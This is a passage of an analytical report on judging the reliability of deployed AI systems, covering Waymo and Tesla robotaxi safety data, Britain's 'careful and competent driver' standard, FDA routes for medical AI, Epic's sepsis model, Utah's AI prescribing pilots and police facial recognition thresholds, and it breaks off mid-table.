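According to Collision Repair Mag, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4 percent higher, but that figure means little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have about two reportable crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Part of the gap between that figure and the 35 percent may exist because the city's police often write no report when nobody is hurt, which makes human drivers look safer in a count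 of all reported crashes.

Waymo adjusts for neighbourhood but not for time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then than people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. None of its cities gets much snow, and the vehicles use only roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The results therefore support a claim about these cities but may not hold elsewhere, such as in Boston when it snows in January.

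Waymo must report nearly every contact, while many human drivers settle minor collisions without reporting them. A correction for unreported injuries therefore raises the human benchmark by almost half. It relies on a national estimate, which Waymo accepts may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82. The figures for airbag deployments are uncorrected and show a similar reduction.

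About half of the driverless vehicles that crash have nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024 and found that empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The airbag figures are a good answer to the objection about empty vehicles.

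A robotaxi that brakes abruptly might cause other drivers to hit it. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers, which suggests that they don't often cause crashes this way. Jang also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

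The company reports are less reliable than they look. Jang used an AI model to classify the written descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. Operators write these descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to follow their account of who hit whom. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact instead for the rear-end comparison.

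**Deaths.** Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human benchmark also includes vehicles that were not at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

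The nearest substitute is the category of serious injury or death, which contains only three Waymo crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would reduce the improvement from 95 to 90 percent, which is still large.

Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation that Waymo built itself.

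The 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of the software, and almost four-fifths of the miles date from after January 2025. Waymo argues that studies of earlier safety technology also pooled different versions, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Both points are correct, but pooling can hide a bad release. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate over the latest 20 million miles, it would add about 13 injury crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 81 percent.

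Waymo approves new software by testing each release against its own criteria, not by using these results. It sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The vendor therefore still decides whether a release is reliable enough, and the crash data help to check that decision afterwards.

### School buses and freeway roadworks

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December.

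The update did not fully solve the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the earlier investigation happened after the update, but that the total is not public. Waymo's fleet was driving much further by then, so its failure rate may have fallen even as the incidents continued. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

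Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. This is weak evidence, since a citation requires somebody to see the violation and report it. A better defence is that human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and surveys of American bus drivers suggest they do so tens of millions of times a year. But a human driver who does this breaks a rule that other drivers mostly follow, while a software fault can affect every car in the fleet.

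Crash statistics could hardly have revealed the fault. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, illegally passes one in 100 of them, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. It would then injure one child every 500 million miles, nearly twice the distance Waymo had driven by June. Waymo's record of 93 percent fewer pedestrian injuries is therefore compatible with a serious fault around school buses.

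The averages also leave out freeways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, but its published comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles, and the IIHS study excluded freeways too. On 17 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways and called its vehicles there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did so because robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

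The order is narrower than the one against Cruise. It withdraws permission for the operating conditions in which the failures occurred and lets the service continue on city streets, where Waymo's evidence is strong. Regulators can only do this if the failures have something recognisable in common, and the Cruise failure did not depend on a type of road.

### What Tesla discloses

Waymo publishes its mileage in each city, the federal report number of each crash it counts, and the data behind its benchmark, so outsiders can redo its crash-rate calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo's mileage was available.

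Tesla publishes how far its customers drive between crashes while using its driver-assistance software. A person supervises the software and can take over, so these figures cannot show how often it would crash without a person supervising it.

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. In October it told investors that the cars had covered more than 250,000 miles. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about 0.8 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been weak evidence that the cars were safe. Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of crashes in 2025 as confidential business information, which kept outsiders from judging how the crashes happened.

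Tesla started its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area that year with a person in the driver's seat, under the kind of permit an ordinary chauffeur company holds. It therefore did not have to convince either California agency that its software could drive alone.

A company with a good record has an obvious reason to publish it, so failing to do so is some reason for doubt. It is not proof of a bad record, since a small fleet has little to report and rivals can learn from detailed data. Regulators could end this uncertainty by requiring every operator to report its driverless miles along with its crashes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that IIHS has called for better national data and says the present system cannot keep up with a large expansion.

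### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen to approve vehicles before use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low.

When judging safety, the secretary must give particular weight to guidance called the statement of safety principles. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. Cruise lost its permits for this kind of conduct.

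The standard is deliberately higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to the government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Law Commissions, which review the law, had earlier offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some wanted a stricter standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

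Nobody knows how often a careful and competent driver crashes. Police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but no one records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo gives this as its reason for having no crash-rate benchmark for such drivers.

Its figures still allow a rough comparison with careful drivers. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as average ones, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 to 64 percent. Waymo would do worse than careful drivers only if their rate were below about 18 percent of the average. That seems unlikely for injury crashes as a whole, since many of them happen to drivers who did nothing wrong. In Swiss Re's comparison, Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, who also have fewer crashes than average.

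The British government cites Waymo's results too, but warns that they come from one company and not from British roads. Under its draft principles, any comparison with human drivers should involve similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

### Who turns the phrase into a test

The transport secretary writes the principles and published a draft on 17 June 2026. The draft has ten principles, none of which contains a number. They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather, and interacting safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services.

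The British government considered a numerical target, such as a collision rate a set percentage below that of human drivers. It decided that British pilots would be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and that crash figures arrive too late for a decision made before deployment. Police data are also unreliable in some areas. These are sound reasons not to base a first permit on a crash rate, but they are less convincing as reasons to have no numerical target later, when the secretary must report every year on how safely the authorised fleet is driving.

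Instead, officials will assess behaviour. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. They intend it first for companies that want to run commercial pilots, and expect it to support full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is working on something similar for automated lane-keeping, but it defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as an examiner, so the same phrase could mean different standards in different countries.

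A behavioural test can catch faults that crash statistics miss. An examiner who sees a car drive past a stopped school bus can fail it before a child is hurt. But a test as short as a human driving test is not enough for software. A person who handles 40 minutes of traffic sensibly can probably handle similar traffic next week, because human skills carry over in ways that examiners understand. Software that handles 300 junctions perfectly may still fail at 1 percent of junctions, by the zero-failure bound. Examiners would need thousands of varied situations, many of them in simulation, and would have to show that the simulation resembles British streets.

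The government also assumes vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible, but Cruise's car behaved correctly by the usual standard when it pulled over after a collision. The annual monitoring will have to test the assumption, which requires the secretary to collect mileage from every operator.

The consultation closed on 9 September. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, called the draft a strong and sensible foundation. Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reports that in November, after a debate among MPs, a motor industry body asked for mandatory competence standards for technicians who work on driverless vehicles. By early December there was no sign of a final statement, and the government still had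 to settle the details of the authorisation process. A United Nations regulation that uses the same "competent and careful" standard should take effect in early 2027, if countries adopt it.

Pilots can start sooner under a separate permit scheme, but taxi-like services need consent from the local taxi licensing authority. In London that is Transport for London, which gives the city a veto that San Francisco lacked. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. Transport for London could refuse a service for adding to traffic even if it met the national safety standard.

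## Medical AI

Much medical AI already needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be used, as Britain plans to require for self-driving vehicles. The FDA has this role because software that diagnoses or treats disease can legally be a medical device. The evidence a vendor needs depends on its software's legal category, and the FDA never reviews some software.

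### Routes to the US market

| Route | When it applies | What the vendor must show |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, or 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same purpose and is as safe and effective as the older one |
| De novo authorisation | The device is new, but its risk is low or moderate | The device is reasonably safe and effective, with controls suited to its risks |
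| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device is reasonably safe and effective, normally on the evidence of clinical trials |
| Change plan | The vendor expects to update an AI device | Which changes it will make, how it will test them, and what they could do to patients |
| Decision-support exemption | The software advises a health professional who can check its reasoning | Nothing to the FDA |

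Nearly all AI medical devices on the US market got there through clearance. A vendor whose program looks for lung nodules might run it on several hundred stored scans and show that it finds about as many as an older product. The vendor usually doesn't have to show that patients live longer. This process is quick, and reasonable if the older product is good, but it makes the older product's performance the threshold for reliability. If each new product can be slightly worse than the last, the standard can fall over a chain of clearances, as it can over a series of small updates.

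AI vendors often want to retrain their models, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a vendor can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (summarised in Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new application for each one.

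The FDA judges the test plan in advance, and the vendor runs the test and interprets the result. This works well if the plan sets an unambiguous pass mark, such as finding at least 90 percent of tumours on 1,000 new scans from five hospitals. A plan that promised only "comparable performance" would let the vendor decide what counts as comparable.

### Advice that escapes review

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

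1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Urgent uses fail the fourth condition because a doctor in a hurry has no time for review and tends to over-rely on the software. The FDA plans not to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate the same program if it predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours. Software that makes recommendations to patients also remains a device.

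The FDA loosened the third condition in January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails it, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency has not explained how it will judge that (National Law Review), so vendors will often make the first judgment themselves. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. Its commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

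For exempt software, the FDA recommends that vendors describe their data and validation results to the professionals who use it. The agency doesn't check these results or set a minimum accuracy, which leaves the review to the doctor. A doctor can check whether one suggested antibiotic fits the guidelines, but can hardly measure the software's error rate. A doctor who receives 20 recommendations a month would need 15 months without an error to rule out a rate above 1 percent.

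### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. Early antibiotics help, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm is a medical device, though the guidance is not binding and does not name specific products.

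Epic built its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

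In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what it called the first independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

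Eight checks for each case found may be reasonable for such a deadly illness. If each check takes a nurse ten minutes, finding one case takes 80 minutes. But most of the sepsis patients the model flagged received antibiotics in time, so doctors had probably noticed them anyway. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 hospital stays flagged.

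In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained why the two AUCs differed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

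Epic replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and that Michigan's alert setting was low. A higher setting would have reduced false alarms but caught even fewer cases. The setting also cannot explain the low AUC, which covers every possible setting. The argument about tuning is better, because hospitals have different patients and the model had never been trained on Michigan's patients.

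In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined whether the original model gave doctors new information. Over 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, its AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47 when they counted only those from before staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its scores partly reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. It also had less information early in a stay.

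Epic responded that other hospitals had published benefits from the same model, including antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44 percent lower odds of dying from sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. These results can be true even if the model predicts badly, because an alarm can hurry staff to a patient they were already worried about, and a hospital that installs one may reorganise its sepsis care at the same time. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to compare the reorganised care with and without the model's scores.

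### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT (2022) reported that the company changed its definition of onset and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version at four health systems that had all done so. Over 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which supports the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original version scored lower at the same sites, from 0.65 to 0.84.

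False alarms remain common. With the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That setting was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alarms than it expected or miss far more cases. At Michigan, the evaluation left out 30 percent of sepsis cases because those patients became septic within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, which the model needs to be reliable. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

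In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version without local training at three hospitals around Boston and did not show staff its scores. Judged once per hospital stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alarms for each true one. When the researchers checked each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one.

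The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, since an alarm can go off repeatedly for the same patient. Many hospitals therefore silence it for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

| Test | Version | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Original | 0.76–0.83 | – |
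| Michigan team, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues, before any treatment | Original | 0.47 | 5% |
| Epic's own figures | Second | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per stay | Second, not trained locally | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Sepsis, unlike fatal robotaxi crashes, is common enough to make testing easy. At a rate of 3.3 percent, a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would see about 165 cases. If it ran the model for a year without showing staff the alerts, it could measure the share of cases caught to within about 8 percentage points. Hospitals had the patients, the records and a strong interest in the result, but Wong and colleagues note that they commonly adopt such tools without testing them first. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of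 the model.

The FDA has reviewed some rival products. A sepsis tool from Bayesian Health received clearance in 2026, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that another, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, scored 0.81 on patients from outside its development data. That is no higher than the figures for Epic's second version, although the patients were different. FDA review does not guarantee a more accurate product, but a review of Epic's model would have forced someone outside the company to examine its definition of sepsis before hundreds of hospitals relied on the model.

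### Utah's prescribing pilots

American states decide who may prescribe drugs. In January 2026, Utah allowed an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Finding no errors would rule out an error rate above 1.2 percent for that class.

Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Four disagreements in 500 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 1.8 percent. Urgent care also differs from prescription renewal, where the hard part is noticing that a patient should stop taking a drug that used to be suitable.

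The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned that prescribing without a doctor's involvement could seriously harm patients. Its members earn money from the visits that such a service replaces, but the objection has merit because a doctor who renews a prescription may ask about a new symptom. A test that only compares treatment plans would not show how often asking matters.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. It treats acne, chooses from a short list of creams and other topical products, and costs from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors.

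| Stage | What the doctor does | What an error-free record rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Error rates above about 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards | Error rates above about 0.6%, counting all 500 patients |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

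These limits come from the zero-failure bound. An AI that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 has a 37 percent chance of completing the first stage without an error, but less than a 1 percent chance of completing all 500 patients without one. The second stage is therefore a much better test, but a patient may already have used the wrong cream by the time the doctor sees the decision. One error among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.9 percent.

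These rates may be good enough for acne creams. Most mistakes would only cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and some patients would otherwise see no doctor at all. The same 0.6 percent would be alarming for a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. Utah's design makes sense for a low-risk use, but the numbers 100 and 500 should not be used for riskier drugs.

The patients who are hardest to treat may also be too few for a reliable test. Suppose 2 percent of patients are pregnant and should avoid one of the usual creams. The first 500 patients would include about ten of them, and ten correct decisions would rule out only error rates above 26 percent for that group. Nolla could test these cases much more cheaply with several hundred invented patients who mention a pregnancy in different ways, or don't mention it until asked.

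The number of errors found also depends on how carefully doctors check the AI's choices. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may approve it out of habit, particularly after seeing 80 sensible ones. Under a stricter method, the doctor would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and a second doctor would judge any differences.

The weekly sample has to catch problems that appear later, for example after an update. Suppose the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 1 percent. The sample would contain an error in only 18 percent of weeks. On average, the doctor would take between five and six weeks to find the first one, and by then about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Returning to full review for the first few hundred patients after each update would find such a problem sooner.

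Utah's pilot is due to last one year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Utah can relax its own prescribing rules but not federal law. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, so a service like Nolla's may also need federal permission.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) described a study published in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, which is more realistic than choosing an answer from a list. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures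 were 80 and 47 percent.

This is strong evidence of capability. The result on typical cases matters most for everyday care and suggests that the AI's advantage is not limited to unusual cases. Access to reference materials also made the comparison fairer. In a similar Microsoft test in 2025, physicians who could not look anything up got only about 20 percent of the journal's cases right.

The physicians still could not examine a patient, ask a colleague or wait a day to see whether the symptoms changed. They were also generalists, while a hospital would usually send a very hard case to a specialist. The human baseline for such cases in a good hospital is therefore probably higher than 36 percent, but the study does not show how much higher.

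The cases also differ from those a clinic usually sees. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, whereas most people with a headache have nothing serious. Suppose one headache patient in 1,000 has a brain tumour, and an AI flags a possible tumour in 83 percent of those who have one and 5 percent of those who don't. It would raise about 60 false alarms for every tumour it found, and each could lead to a scan and weeks of worry. Epic's sepsis alarm had the same problem, which can't be detected by testing an AI only on hard cases with confirmed diagnoses.

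An accuracy score of 80 percent doesn't show whether the AI's errors were harmless, such as mistaking one mild virus for another, or dangerous, such as sending home a patient who was having a heart attack. A hospital could begin as the Boston hospitals did, by running the system silently on real patients and comparing its diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. It could then randomly assign some doctors to use the system and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This trial would also show whether doctors follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

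### Rules for generative AI

The FDA's usual routes for authorizing medical devices are hard to apply to generative AI, which produces free text and can respond to almost any question. There may be no older device to compare it with, and testers cannot list everything it might recommend. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for advice on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards.

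The FDA's framework sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm an incorrect output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). In the cost rule, that harm corresponds to the loss from a failure. A device's independence affects how many of its errors reach the patient, since nobody is there to catch them when it acts alone.

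The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI companies among others, supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products. The AMA also wants oversight based on risk. More than 500 comments gave competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

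It is easier to agree that medical AI should be rated on how independently it acts and how much harm it can do than to decide how to combine the two ratings. An acne service that prescribes by itself can do little harm, while a patient can die if a sepsis alarm misses a case, even though the alarm leaves every decision to the staff. The FDA will have to decide which kind of device needs more evidence, and how much doctors' supervision should count when they have little time to question its output.

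## Police facial recognition in Britain

British police also rely on people to catch software's mistakes. Facial recognition software suggests whose face is in an image, and an officer decides what to do. In live facial recognition, a camera scans passers-by and the software alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In retrospective facial recognition, police search a database of stored photographs for a person who appears in an image from a past crime, such as a frame of CCTV footage. In March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, and forces across the UK used retrospective facial recognition.

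No regulator has to approve either use beforehand. The police buy the software and control the setting that determines which mistakes it makes.

### How the match threshold works

The software reduces each face to a set of measurements and gives each pair of faces a similarity score, commonly between 0 and 1. It reports a possible match if the score reaches the match threshold, which is a software setting rather than a reliability threshold.

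Suppose a CCTV image scores 0.87 against the right man's custody photograph and 0.82 against a stranger's. With the threshold at 0.80, police get both names. At 0.85 they get only the right one, and at 0.90 they get neither. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, because differences in lighting, angle and age can lower the score between photographs of the same person. Better software can reduce both kinds of error.

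The best setting depends on how much harm each type of error does, as in the B/L rule. A false alert from a live camera may delay someone for ten minutes, while a false match in a murder inquiry could lead to an arrest. A missed match may leave a violent offender free.

### Rare errors and false alerts

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 percent of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 people who are not on it. It therefore produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. The police can truthfully say that the software wrongly flags only one in 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist, even though, as a critic could point out, about half of its alerts are wrong.

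The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

| Wanted people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

Police can improve the result by putting cameras where they have reason to expect wanted people, or by raising the threshold. If a higher setting detected 80 percent of wanted people and gave one false alert per 100,000 others, the crowd with 10 wanted people would produce 8 true alerts and one false one, but the system would miss one more wanted person than at the lower setting.

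### The Bridges ruling on secret training data

A force can choose a sensible threshold only if it knows how often the software makes mistakes, and for which people. In 2020 the court in *Bridges v South Wales Police* had to decide what a force must do when the vendor will not provide that information. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition cameras about 70 times and scanned Ed Bridges twice, once at a protest, according to slides by his solicitor (Goulding, 2021). Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies could discriminate.

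NEC, the Japanese vendor, kept its training data confidential. Its witness said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Bridges's expert, Dr Jain, acknowledged that he could not tell whether the software discriminated without access to the data.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty. The judges accepted that NEC, the software vendor, might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but said the police could not pass their duty to a vendor and had never tried to establish for themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match, but the judges did not think this was enough, partly because people also misidentify faces. The court did not find that the software was biased. It separately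 ruled that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying problem as how to divide the burden of testing and proof between the government and the person affected. A passer-by cannot run thousands of faces through police software, so requiring Bridges to prove bias would have protected almost any system from challenge. The police can run such a test without the training data if they have photographs of people whose identity, sex and ethnicity they already know.

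Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, explains that the ruling has a limit, because the duty concerns how a decision is made and does not guarantee an outcome. A force that finds a bias must take it seriously, but this duty does not automatically oblige it to stop using the software. Other parts of equality law prohibit discrimination itself.

### Tests of live cameras

A year after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police obtained Home Office funding to have NEC's software tested in realistic conditions. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, separately tested its use with live cameras, in searches of stored images and in checks from officers' phones.

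With live cameras and a threshold of 0.6, the software correctly matched 89 percent of people on the watchlist and falsely matched 0.017 percent of everyone else, or about one person in 6,000, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. In a crowd of 100,000 with 10 wanted people, that would mean about 9 true alerts and 17 false ones. A longer watchlist also raises the false match rate, because each extra name is another person a passer-by might resemble.

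Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at that setting. This is reassuring, but a test with few false matches can miss a real difference in error rates. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that the software had significant race and sex biases and that the public had to trust the police to choose settings that reduced them.

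Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. In March, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported on a second live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, which it had tested on data collected for the NEC study.

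### Tests of searches in stored photographs

Police search for suspects in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the search software they use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5.

The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers: actors, extras and police cadets. They placed one photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out, so any match was false.

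| Match threshold | Searches that missed a person who was in the database | Searches for an absent person that gave a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

On these photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 seems worthwhile, because it eliminates more than nine-tenths of the false matches and loses fewer than two correct matches in 100.

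The errors fell very unevenly on different groups.

| Group | False matches at 0.80, all | Women | Men | Right person found at 0.90, all |
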